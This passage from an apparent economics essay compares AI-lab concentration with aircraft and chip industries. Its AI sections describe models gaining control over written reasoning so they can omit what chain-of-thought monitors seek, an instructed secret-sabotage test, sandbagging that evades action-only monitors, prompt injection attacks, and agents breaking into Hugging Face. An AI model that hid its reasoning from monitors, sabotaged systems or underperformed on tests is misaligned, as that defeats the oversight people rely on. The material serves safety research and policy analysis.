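|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 32% | 4% |
| Half | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| Perfect | 80% | 0% | 20% |

For a hospital that could switch to the second lab's system, the chance that both systems are unsafe (the last column) matters most, so correlation makes the hospital much less secure. But if any one unsafe system could cause a global catastrophe, the chance that at least one is unsafe matters more, and perfect correlation lowers that chance from 36 to 20 percent. Homogenisation is most harmful when a working alternative would have limited the damage.

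### How similar products can start a race

Correlation also affects when firms launch. The two firms in Choi and colleagues' model launch in the first of two periods or, if they test privately first, in the second. If λ is the chance that a product is unsafe and ρ is the correlation, from 0 to 1, both products are safe with probability

(1 − λ)² + ρλ(1 − λ).

With λ at 0.2, this gives the 0.64 and 0.80 in the table above.

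In an example with invented numbers, a safe product earns 1 in each period for a firm that has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs the firm 4.7 in liability. If a product has an 80 percent chance of being safe, launching in the first period has an expected result of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4.7, or −0.14, before counting later profits. Private tests detect every unsafe product, so the two firms would earn most if both waited. But a firm that launches a safe product alone keeps 70 percent of the market when its rival arrives, instead of the 50 percent it would have had if both had waited.

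Those extra 20 percentage points matter only if both products are safe. If the rival's product is unsafe, its tests keep it off the market, and the other firm gets the whole market whenever it launches. The gain from being early is therefore 0.2 × 0.64, or 0.128, when the products are independent, and 0.2 × 0.80, or 0.16, when they are perfectly correlated. Only the second figure exceeds the expected loss of 0.14.

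Over both periods, the firms' expected profits are:

| What the firms do | Independent products | Perfectly correlated products |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.48 each | 0.40 each |
| One launches early | 0.47 for the early firm, 0.35 for the other | 0.42 for the early firm, 0.24 for the other |
| Both launch early | 0.41 each | 0.33 each |

When the products are independent, a firm does slightly better to wait if it expects its rival to wait, but it does better to launch if it expects the rival to launch, partly because the two would split the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this fear of missing out. When the products are perfectly correlated, each firm does better to launch early whatever its rival does, so both launch and earn 0.33 instead of the 0.40 they could have had.

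### When firms wait for a rival to go first

The opposite can happen if private tests are less reliable. In this example, the products are still perfectly correlated and the early firm's share is still 70 percent, but tests catch only 70 percent of unsafe products and liability is 7.5. A firm can then learn with certainty from its rival's launch whether its own product is safe, which it can't do from its tests.

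If one firm launches early, it can expect to lose 0.14, while the firm that waits and watches earns 0.24. Neither wants to go first, so both wait and earn about 0.02 each, instead of the 0.05 they would have earned by launching together. Better tests would make each firm rely less on its rival's experience, but they could also bring back the race.

Waiting costs the firms money but may not hurt the public. Choi and colleagues find that society is better off when neither firm launches early, if an accident would do enough damage and the two periods matter equally. In that case, a delay that investors consider excessive could be right for everyone else.

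Frontier labs release new models every few months, which looks more like the race than the waiting game. To prevent a race, Choi and colleagues recommend higher liability for more harmful products, a smaller advantage for the first firm and more diverse technology. The case for diversity is weaker than it appears, because their model fixes each product's chance of being unsafe and leaves out safety research. If two independent systems each have a 20 percent chance of being unsafe, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one is unsafe and a 4 percent chance that both are. If a common design helped labs halve each system's risk to 10 percent, but meant that the systems were either both safe or both unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe system would fall to 10 percent, while the chance of two would rise to 10 percent.

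### Why written reasoning is a fragile safeguard

The value of past safety research also depends on whether models keep the features it relies on. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gave two reasons why monitoring written reasoning works. A transformer can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, so it has to write out intermediate steps on difficult tasks. Models also struggled to leave information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

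Neither fact was certain to last. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), co-written by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, described chain-of-thought monitoring as a new and fragile opportunity. It warned that there was "no guarantee that the current degree of visibility will persist" (Fortune, 2025). According to the paper, reasoning could drift away from readable English, training could directly or indirectly reward models for hiding things, and new architectures could move reasoning out of text.

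In March 2026, OpenAI still found models' reasoning "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported a clear decline. Astra wrote shorter and less informative reasoning than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and could do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. It was also much better at following instructions about its reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. In texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, it did so 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5. A model with that much control over its reasoning could leave out whatever a monitor was looking for.

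Monitoring still has some value. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning a task required inside innocent-looking text. When researchers told Astra to secretly sabotage a simulated company system, a sensitive monitor that could see its reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. The monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice did less well and sometimes failed to treat the sabotage as urgent. These tests show what Astra can do when instructed. Overall, OpenAI found it less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety rules.

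Other labs have reported similar problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind described its Gemini 4 Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than earlier models, though its reasoning was still legible, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its strongest models. The three leading labs have relied on the same safeguard, and it is weakening at all of them at about the same time. A safety method that several labs share can therefore fail at all of them at once, just as a shared product can.

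### Did a new design cause the decline?

News reports attributed part of the decline to a change in Astra's architecture. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) describes Astra as a looped transformer, which sends its internal numbers through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. The extra passes add computation without adding readable text. Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched ordinary ones in studies while using 50 to 90 percent less computing power, which gives labs a strong commercial reason to adopt them.

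The researcher Sebastian Raschka thinks the alarm is overdone, because running 22 layers twice, as one small open model does, is much like having 44 layers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the longest chain of internal steps in Astra was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Critics worry more about future models, because a lab might be able to add loops with little retraining. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that the largest looped model in published research uses only two loops, whereas a smaller one averaged 32. Adding loops may therefore soon stop improving performance, but nobody outside the labs knows whether that holds for frontier models.

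OpenAI was quite confident that the architecture had not caused Astra's greater control over its reasoning. In November, its *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found several causes for the wider trend. Better pre-training and some architectural changes help models reason without text, while reinforcement learning and training on other models' output can increase their control over what they write. The paper concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they grow more intelligent. A safety method can therefore lose its value even if the industry keeps the same broad design.

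### What hidden reasoning would destroy

The loss would be much greater if models reasoned entirely in internal numbers, as a small model did in Hao and colleagues' experiments. Davies and Bearman describe monitoring as a chain of conditions. The reasoning must exist in text and be necessary for hard tasks, people must be able to read it, it must reflect what the model computed, and a monitor must find harm in it that the model's actions alone would not reveal. Without the text, none of the other conditions could hold, and monitors built to read it would become useless, along with tests of whether it matches the model's computation and training methods like Anwar and colleagues'.

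Investigators would also lose models' written reasoning as evidence. According to Tech Brew, they used it to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Tests of what a model does would still work on the new design. Monitors that see only a model's actions can often catch obvious acts, such as deleting important files. They do much worse when a model deliberately performs badly on a safety test, because the result can look like an honest failure. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests training another model to translate hidden reasoning into text. OpenAI is investigating monitors that read a model's internal numbers directly. Researchers would have to show that either approach works on the new design, and a lab might release several models before they could.

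A lab that changes its design would save computing power and might gain customers, and rivals might then copy the new design to keep up. Research that many labs, universities and non-profit groups had built for the old design would lose its value. The lab would bear only part of this loss. The rest is an externality, so the lab could profit from a change that leaves the industry as a whole less able to detect misbehaviour.

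### When a stable design helps and when it traps the industry

A stable design helps safety if researchers can inspect it, if its faults show up before they do irreversible harm, and if labs can correct those faults without starting over. Aircraft makers have had decades to find and fix faults in broadly similar airliners, while AI labs have had only a few years with reasoning models.

Prompt injection shows both the benefit and the danger of keeping a design. In this attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an AI agent will read. A language model receives its user's instructions and the outside text as one stream of tokens, so the weakness comes partly from the design. Better training has still helped. In OpenAI's automated tests, the success rate of these attacks fell from 3.77 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21 percent with Astra. But if each attempt had an independent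 0.21 percent chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

A design that kept instructions separate from other text might remove this weakness. But it would have to compete with transformers, which have had years of testing and already have chips and software that suit them. At first it would probably be less capable, and even its safety would be harder to prove, because nobody would yet know its faults. An industry can therefore stay with a poor design because it has learned to manage that design's faults.

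Whether to change a common design depends on the risk that remains. If more research keeps reducing that risk, changing the design throws away useful knowledge. If the risk comes from the design itself and one failure could be catastrophic, changing it may be worthwhile, and will be easier before a few large labs have built everything around it. Written reasoning, for example, is worth preserving as long as it shows what a model is doing. It offers much less protection if the model can write whatever its monitors want to read, even if the architecture hasn't changed.

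## Aircraft: a shared design, shared lessons and two remaining makers

Airliner makers have kept the same basic design for more than sixty years, and flying has become far safer in that time. A shakeout also left the industry with two large makers. Its history can help show whether the improvement in safety came from the common design, the small number of makers or the way the industry learns from accidents.

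### Two designs that became standard

The Douglas DC-3, which entered service in 1936, was an all-metal aircraft with two piston engines at the front of its wings, retractable landing gear and a skin that carried much of the load. *Breakthrough innovations in aircraft and the intellectual property system, 1900-1975* (Mowery, 2015) reports that it cost nearly 50 percent less to operate than the Ford Trimotor of a decade earlier. According to the economist Almarin Phillips, DC-3s made up more than 86 percent of deliveries to the main American airlines between 1936 and 1941.

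In 1931 a Fokker airliner with wooden wings crashed and killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach, and the US government barred the type from carrying passengers. Airlines urgently needed a replacement, which helped lead to Boeing's all-metal 247 and then to the Douglas series.

The shakeout among aircraft makers began before the DC-3. Jaworski and Smyth (2018), in *Shakeout in the Early Commercial Airframe Industry*, found that the number of makers peaked in 1929, seven years before the DC-3 entered service, and then fell sharply even though passenger numbers grew. Government orders kept some companies with weak commercial sales in business. Boeing averaged only 4.3 percent of the commercial market for 25 years before its 707 succeeded. Companies that had built bombers during the Second World War were more likely than others to sell airliners after it.

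The 707, which entered service in 1958, set the second standard. Its swept-back wings delayed the sharp rise in drag that occurs near the speed of sound. Its engines hung in pods below the wings, where mechanics could reach them easily and a fire was less likely to spread. Boeing had learned to build such aircraft through its work for the Air Force. In *The U.S. commercial aircraft industry*, Mowery and Rosenberg (2010) treat the industry as part of a wider postwar shift towards federal funding of American research. By Mowery's figures, aircraft companies paid for about a sixth of the industry's research between 1945 and 1982, while the Defense Department paid for almost three-quarters.

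A best-selling design isn't always one that other companies follow. Frenken and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Scaling Trajectories in Civil Aircraft (1913-1997)*, tested this by comparing the proportions of 143 airliners. They took six figures for each aircraft (engine power, wingspan, length, take-off weight, speed and range), divided each figure by each of the others, and converted the 30 ratios into shares that add up to 1. If the shares are p₁ to p₃₀ for an earlier aircraft and q₁ to q₃₀ for a later one, the distance between the two designs is

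I = Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / pᵢ).

The distance between an earlier and a later aircraft is zero if their proportions are identical, whatever their sizes. By this measure, the DC-3 and the 707 at first shaped only their own makers' later designs. The rest of the industry followed the proportions of the larger DC-4 and did not converge on a common jet design until the 1980s, about 30 years after the 707 appeared.

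The measure is crude. Weight is in kilograms, so two of the 30 ratios, weight to length and weight to wingspan, make up about 74 percent of the DC-3's total and dominate any comparison with it. The measure also omits engine placement. But the long delay is plausible, since Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas were still building airliners with a third engine in the tail in the 1970s.

Keeping a design gave makers time to improve it. Rosenberg and Thompson, in *Technological Change and Productivity Growth in the Air Transport Industry*, measured an airliner's productivity as its speed times its number of seats. They found that each new development also lowered the cost of carrying a passenger one mile. Mowery shows that much of the gain came after a model entered service. Douglas stretched the DC-8 from 123 to 251 seats, improved its wings and engines, and cut its operating cost per seat-mile by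 more than half. Airlines also learned from experience how often jet engines needed maintenance.

### From five makers to two

In 1960 five Western companies were building jet airliners that were large for their time: Boeing, Douglas and Convair in the United States, de Havilland in Britain and Sud Aviation in France. Convair stopped a few years later after heavy losses. Douglas ran short of cash and merged with McDonnell, a maker of fighter aircraft, in 1967. In 1977 Britain combined its main aircraft makers into British Aerospace, which soon joined Airbus, a European group founded in 1970. Lockheed announced in 1981 that it would stop building airliners, and Boeing merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997. China's COMAC has since entered the market, but Boeing and Airbus still build nearly all large airliners.

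The rising cost of a new design was a major reason for the exits. According to Mowery, the DC-3 cost about $3 million to develop, the DC-8 $112 million and the Boeing 747 nearly $2 billion. The latest large airliners have cost more than $20 billion. Makers also learn as they build, so doubling total output cuts the cost of each aircraft by as much as 20 percent. Two similar models that split a market can therefore both lose money. Lockheed's L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10 competed for the same airlines, and neither was a commercial success.

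Makers of jet and turboprop engines avoided this outcome. In *The history of the commercial jet engine industry*, Bonaccorsi and Giuri (2000) found that few companies entered the industry and none left over 40 years. They attribute this to the network of ties between engine suppliers and aircraft makers.

*A Dynamic Analysis of the Market for Wide-Bodied Commercial Aircraft* (Benkard, 2004) found that prices stayed low even though the market had few makers. A maker has reason to sell its first aircraft cheaply, because each sale gives it, rather than its rival, experience that lowers later costs.

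### How makers came to share their lessons

Public research gave rival makers access to the same knowledge. The National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), an American agency founded in 1915, completed a wind tunnel in 1927 that could hold full-size aircraft. Douglas used NACA's work on wing shapes, engine covers and retractable landing gear in the DC-3. According to Mowery's *Federal Funding of Research and Development in Transportation*, NACA and its successor, NASA, ran test facilities that saved companies from duplicating one another's work. NACA also backed a system in which makers licensed patents to each other.

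Certification requires makers to apply some of this knowledge. Before airlines can carry passengers in a new type of aircraft, its maker must show a regulator that the aircraft meets published rules on matters such as structural strength and engine failure. If a crash reveals a weakness, the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can order every American operator of that type to fix it, and can change the rules for all makers' future designs.

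Accident investigators are usually independent of the officials who certified the aircraft. The American National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has been separate from the transport department since 1975. Under international rules dating from 1951, investigators aim to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. American law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so companies and crews have less to fear from being frank. Makers take part because they know the aircraft best, although this gives them a chance to influence the result. Investigators publish their findings, so rivals can check their own designs for the same fault.

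Near misses provide further warnings. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of them from pilots and air traffic controllers. NASA cannot punish anyone, so admitting a mistake to it is safer than admitting one to the FAA.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner in passenger service in May 1952. It flew much higher than piston airliners, so its cabin had to withstand a larger pressure difference, which stretched the metal skin on every flight. On 10 January 1954, a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets while engineers modified them to address every cause they thought likely. Engineers Ireland's *Beyond the limits of imagination* reports that the aircraft returned to service within ten weeks, although nobody had found the cause. Sixteen days later, another Comet broke up near Naples,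 killing 21 people.

British government researchers at Farnborough then put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank of water. They pumped more water into the cabin until the pressure matched that of a flight at 40,000 feet, while jacks bent the wings as rough air would. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that this reproduced the wear of a three-hour flight in five minutes. Water compresses much less than air, so a rupture would not blow the fuselage apart and destroy the evidence.

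The cabin split near a window after about 3,060 flights, roughly 1,230 of them real and the rest simulated. De Havilland had aimed for 10,000, according to Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety*. The cause was metal fatigue, in which small cracks grow with each load until the structure gives way. Meanwhile, the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* reports that salvage crews searching the sea off Elba had recovered 70 percent of the wreck by the end of August 1954. The wreckage had fatigue cracks beside an opening for a radio aerial in the cabin roof.

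De Havilland had tested a section of the Comet's cabin for fatigue in 1953, the year after the aircraft entered service, and it had survived about 16,000 cycles. But engineers had previously put the same section under about twice the normal pressure, which slightly stretched the metal around the openings and made the section more resistant to fatigue than the cabins the company sold.

A public inquiry published the findings, and a minister accepted its recommendations in February 1955, according to Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament. The recommendations included protecting pressure cabins better against fatigue and having manufacturers make fuller use of government research facilities.

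American makers could read the inquiry's findings. Boeing had already given the 707 a thicker skin than the Comet's, with metal straps to stop a tear from spreading, so the 707's strength was not entirely due to the inquiry. But John Cunningham, de Havilland's chief test pilot, later recalled that his American rivals had admitted the same thing would have happened to them. From 1956, American rules encouraged makers to design aircraft that could survive the failure of a single part, instead of relying on a prediction of how long the part would last.

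De Havilland's competitors benefited from what it learned, at its own expense, from the Comet's failures. The investigation and repairs took four years, and by then the 707 and DC-8 dominated the market, according to the Science Museum's *Section of upper fuselage of Comet G-ALYP showing fatigue cracks*. A company in that position has a commercial reason to keep the cause of a failure to itself, so an industry can't rely on voluntary disclosure.

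### Why flying became safer

*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024), by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra, estimates passengers' risk of death worldwide. The last column gives the number of Western companies building large jet airliners, leaving out Soviet makers and builders of small regional jets.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Makers at the start of the period |
|---|---|---|
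| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | 5 |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 5 |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 3 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 2 |

The risk fell 39-fold. It roughly halved from each decade to the next until 2007, whether there were five makers or two, and then fell by almost two-thirds in the following decade. The faster fall is only weak evidence that a duopoly helped, because airlines were still flying many aircraft designed when there were more makers, and regulation and training were also improving.

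Nobody can divide the credit for the improvement precisely, because the changes overlapped and supported one another. But each mainly reduced particular kinds of accident:

- **Design.** The 707 and DC-8 had roughly four fatal accidents per million flights, according to Boeing's accident statistics, while types introduced since the 1980s have had well under one. The difference exaggerates the effect of design, since the early jets flew with poorer navigation aids and weather forecasts.
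- **Engines.** Jet engines proved far more reliable than large piston engines. Before regulators let a two-engined airliner fly up to three hours from the nearest airport, they expected its engines to average no more than about one shutdown in 50,000 hours.
- **Air traffic control.** In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, where controllers were not keeping aircraft apart, and 128 people died. The United States then created the FAA and extended its radar coverage. Devices that tell one crew to climb and the other to descend later reduced the risk of collision further.
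- **Training.** Investigators of several crashes in the 1970s found that junior crew members had noticed a danger but had not pressed the captain to act. Airlines began teaching crews to challenge one another and share the work.

An airline's profits may also affect its accident rate, but the effect Rose found was tiny compared with a 39-fold improvement. Most of these changes followed accidents that investigators had publicly explained.

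### The 737 MAX: pressure in a duopoly

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, whose new engines were expected to improve fuel efficiency by up to 15 percent. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes how quickly Boeing changed its plans in response. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner business told employees that he saw no compelling case for putting new engines on the 737 and that Boeing would probably build a new aircraft instead. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines, the MAX. An outside analyst put the cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for an all-new aircraft.

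The original 737 dated from 1967. The 737 MAX's larger engines sat differently on the wings, which affected its stability in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high relative to the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. If that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. Most pilots didn't know MCAS existed. Boeing also wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training, which made the MAX easier to sell.

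The FAA let some Boeing employees check the design on its behalf, because few outsiders know an aircraft as well as its maker. One of these employees raised concerns in 2016 about faulty sensor data and repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them on to the FAA. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted activation within four seconds. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, a delay the pilot considered catastrophic.

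On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had triggered MCAS more than 20 times. The day before, a different crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft because a third pilot in the cockpit realised they could cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. That crew's captain didn't record this in the maintenance log.

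The FAA reminded pilots of the emergency procedure and let the MAX keep flying. That December it estimated that, without a fix, about 15 more MAXs would crash over the life of the fleet. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another sensor failure, killing 157 people and bringing the total deaths to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European Union and Canada had done so. Boeing and the FAA had known about the danger from MCAS while the MAX kept flying, whereas nobody knew what was wrong with the Comet when it returned to service.

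Official accounts of the causes differ. Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on one sensor, Boeing's assumptions about pilots, a miscalibrated replacement sensor and poor maintenance records. Ethiopian investigators mostly blamed MCAS, while the NTSB thought they had paid too little attention to the crew's actions. Boeing's chief executive described the false activation of MCAS as one link in a chain of events, and the company pointed out that pilots had an established procedure for stopping it.

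Boeing and the FAA also suggested that the certification had followed the rules, and a draft FAA review in early 2019 reached the same conclusion. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) instead describes the single sensor as a breach of an FAA requirement. Democratic staff wrote the committee's main report, so its judgements about motives deserve more caution than the internal documents it quotes. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

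Rivalry explains Boeing's hurry better than lack of money does. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites research showing that Boeing spent $43.1 billion on share buybacks between 2013 and 2019, more than four times the estimated cost of a new aircraft. In a duopoly, every customer Boeing lost would go to Airbus and might stay for decades, since changing supplier means retraining pilots and mechanics. Airbus faced the same rivalry but had less pressure to compromise, because the A320 was a newer design with more room under its wings for large engines.

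Having only two makers also limited how much airlines could punish Boeing for the crashes. Airbus had years of orders to fill, so most airlines had little choice but to wait for a repaired MAX. The crashes still cost Boeing nearly $19 billion by January 2020, but its safety problems continued. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX because workers had not refitted four bolts. The FAA then capped Boeing's production rate, which reduced its incentive to rush. A third maker might have given airlines an alternative, but it could also have added to the pressure on Boeing in 2011.

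### Which of these conditions AI has

AI labs share a broad design, as aircraft makers do, but they replace their models much faster. Douglas built the DC-8 for 15 years, and Boeing built the 747 for about 50. A lab may retire a model within a year, before users have found many of its faults. Lessons from one model help with the next only if the two fail in similar ways.

AI accidents are also easier to miss. An airliner crash leaves wreckage and a list of the dead, whereas a company may never learn that a model helped a fraudster or sabotaged its code. But AI investigators have an advantage over those who studied the Comet. If a lab keeps the model's weights and a record of what happened, investigators can rerun an exact copy of the failed system thousands of times. They need the lab's permission unless the law gives them access.

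The largest gap between AI and aviation is in compulsory sharing. A California law passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but no AI investigator has powers like the NTSB's to obtain a company's records and publish the cause of a failure. When METR examined Anthropic in 2026, the company chose what the evaluators could publish. If a company keeps a fault private, other developers don't know to check their own models for it.

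Airlines also have more reason to demand safety than most AI customers do. They buy expensive aircraft, employ experts who can question the maker, and lose business after a crash. Their pilots share the danger with passengers. A business that buys an AI model may test it just as carefully for errors that would hurt its own work, but probably not for harm to strangers.

A merger between labs would not fill any of these gaps. Independent investigation and compulsory publication could begin while there are still many labs. They would be useful even if models kept changing, because labs could learn from one another's failures before repeating them.

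## What firms publish: evidence from semiconductors and AI

Aircraft makers learn from one another's crashes because independent investigators publish the causes. AI labs mostly decide what to reveal, and a shakeout would change what they gain and lose by doing so. The semiconductor industry is a useful comparison because the number of companies making the most advanced chips has fallen from more than twenty to three, and those companies have long had to choose between publishing discoveries and keeping them secret.

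### Why firms publish and why they hide

Publishing helps a firm recruit, because researchers want other scientists to know their work. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compared job offers made to the same biologists and found that firms that let them publish offered roughly 25 percent less pay.

A firm may also publish to win trust, since customers and regulators have more reason to believe a safety claim that outsiders can check. It may also want others to adopt its methods. In 2024 Anthropic published a standard for connecting models to other software, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it, so a tool built for one company's models could work with the others'. A lab that releases open weights can benefit from outsiders' improvements.

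Firms hide findings mainly because rivals could use them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a discovery earns a firm an extra $5 million for each month its rivals lack it, and that they would need 12 months to make it themselves. If a published paper let them copy it in two months, the firm would lose ten months of extra earnings, or $50 million. If they still needed ten months because they had to build new equipment, it would lose only $10 million. The better recruitment that comes from publishing might be worth $10 million but probably not $50 million.

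AI training methods are often quick to copy. DeepSeek published its method for training reasoning models in January 2025, and university researchers reproduced it on a small scale within weeks.

A firm's incentive to publish also depends on what it has found. A capability finding, such as a cheaper way to train a model, is usually worth most while it is secret. A lab loses less by publishing a safety finding, such as a test for deception, and may gain if the finding prevents an accident at a rival that would turn the public against the whole industry. But safety findings are hard to separate from capability findings. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's risk assessment because it could have helped other developers build stronger models. A detailed account of a weakness can also help attackers.

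Firms have a strong motive to withhold incident reports, even though these reports seldom teach rivals how to build a better product. A report identifies the company at fault and gives lawyers and customers evidence to use against it, while most of the benefit goes to other firms that can avoid the same mistake. Companies won't publish their own failures to attract recruits or gain scientific prestige, so aviation relies on the law to get incidents reported.

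### From 27 chip makers to three

Chip makers introduce a new manufacturing process every few years to fit more transistors, the switches that do the computing, onto each chip. They name each generation after a length in nanometres, which was once the size of a real feature on the chip but is now mostly a marketing label.

| Process generation | Approximate year | Companies with factories |
|---|---|---|
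| 180 nm | 1999 | 27 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 19 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 14 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 14 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 10 |
| 22/20 nm | 2012 | 6 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 3 |

The years and the first five counts come from the lists in WikiChip's *Technology Node*, and the sixth comes from the trade site SemiWiki. The last three makers are Intel, Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Leading-edge foundry roadmaps for TSMC, Intel and Samsung*.

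The early counts are approximate. WikiChip includes companies that reached a generation long after the leaders, such as SkyWater, which was founded in 2017. Its 45 nm list also leaves out Fujitsu, Renesas, Texas Instruments and Toshiba, which all had 45 nm factories according to SemiWiki. Adding them would bring the count to 14 and make the later fall steeper.

Rising costs were probably the main cause. The price of a leading-edge factory rose by about 11 percent a year for 25 years, reaching about $7 billion in 2017, while chip sales grew by about 5 percent a year. A company therefore needed a growing share of the market to pay for each new factory.

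Most of the companies that dropped out still sell chips. Some design their own and pay TSMC or Samsung to make them. Others, including GlobalFoundries and UMC, chose to stay with older generations of manufacturing technology, as the Hoover Institution notes. AI labs that give up pre-training and build on other companies' models are making a similar choice.

### What chip makers told one another

Chip makers have presented their new transistors at an annual engineering conference, the International Electron Devices Meeting, since the 1950s. They use the papers to advertise their progress to customers and potential recruits, but seldom include enough detail for others to copy the process. When Intel described its 45 nm transistors in 2007, it reported how well they performed but did not name the metals in one crucial layer. Specialist firms soon cut the chips open and identified the metals.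 A finished chip reveals much less about the hundreds of manufacturing steps behind it, so companies can describe the product fairly openly and keep the manufacturing process secret.

Engineers also passed on knowledge privately. *How Does Knowledge Flow?* (Appleyard, 1996) found that public sources of technical data mattered more in semiconductors than in steel, and more in Japan than in the United States. American companies preferred private channels, such as conversations between engineers who know each other. The evidence came from 134 employees of chip companies and their equipment suppliers, only 27 of them at Japanese firms, so the comparison between countries is tentative. The study does show that people shared knowledge with competitors despite fierce competition.

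Engineers also carried knowledge with them when they changed jobs. *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* used patent citations to trace how the ideas behind important chip inventions spread. It found that ideas tended to stay within a region only in certain places, particularly Silicon Valley, and that inventors' moves between firms influenced how far ideas spread locally. A company has more reason to resist such moves when it has only one or two close rivals. Taiwan's courts barred Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, from working for Samsung until the end of 2015.

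### The shared roadmap

In the early 1990s American chip makers began to publish a joint roadmap of the technical problems they would have to solve for each new generation of chips, and by when. Suppliers of chemicals, lenses and machines could learn from it what the industry would need, but not how any one company planned to use those products. Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, describes how it grew into an international roadmap as the industry came to depend on suppliers around the world.

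The roadmap was meant to speed the industry up, and Flamm concludes that it apparently did. New generations, which had arrived about every three years, began to arrive every two. Each one halved the area of a transistor and, because the cost of processing a given area of silicon rose only slowly, roughly halved its cost. Over six years, a transistor's cost would fall to a quarter of its starting level at the old pace and to an eighth at the new one. The roadmap may not explain all of the speedup, since Flamm notes that Intel had fallen behind makers of memory chips and was already introducing generations every two years to catch up.

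The arrangement weakened as the number of leading-edge makers fell. Flamm dates the last official roadmap, which was incomplete, to 2012, and says Intel and others reportedly withdrew around then. A reorganised version ended with a final report in 2016. Having fewer makers may have contributed, because a few large companies can negotiate with suppliers directly. But the technology was also reaching physical limits. Intel introduced its 14 nm generation in 2014 and did not expect to sell products from the next one before late 2018, so a common timetable was becoming less useful.

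Chipmakers continued to cooperate by investing in a shared supplier. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung all bought shares in ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing circuit patterns, and helped pay for its research. All three wanted better machines that none could have justified developing alone. They could share the cost of the equipment and still compete over how well they used it.

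### What SEMATECH did to research spending

The most ambitious attempt to share research was SEMATECH, a consortium that 14 American chip companies founded in 1987 because they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. The US government paid almost half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, but no less than $1 million and no more than $15 million. SEMATECH did not design or sell chips. About 220 of its 400 technical staff were on loan from member companies, and they worked together in Texas for six to thirty months before returning to their employers. Several executives said this personal contact was the easiest way to pass on what the consortium had learned.

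SEMATECH's members at first kept much of the benefit for themselves. Suppliers who developed equipment with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year, and only members could license its knowledge for the first two years. SEMATECH dropped both rules after critics objected, although members could still get new equipment six to nine months early. It also shifted money from shared experiments towards grants to equipment makers. Three members that disliked this shift left in 1992 and 1993.

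Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, asked how membership in SEMATECH affected companies' total research spending, including their payments to the consortium. They thought members might have spent more, because the consortium committed them to work that would benefit everyone but that each would otherwise have left to others, or less, because they no longer had to repeat one another's experiments.

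Irwin and Klenow compared 71 American chip firms, including six of Sematech's 14 founding members, from 1970 to 1993. They controlled for a firm's age, its research spending the year before, lasting differences between firms and industry-wide changes in each year. Membership was associated with a fall of 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points in research spending as a share of sales. Using a middle figure of 1.4 points, they estimated that members spent about $300 million a year less than they otherwise would have.

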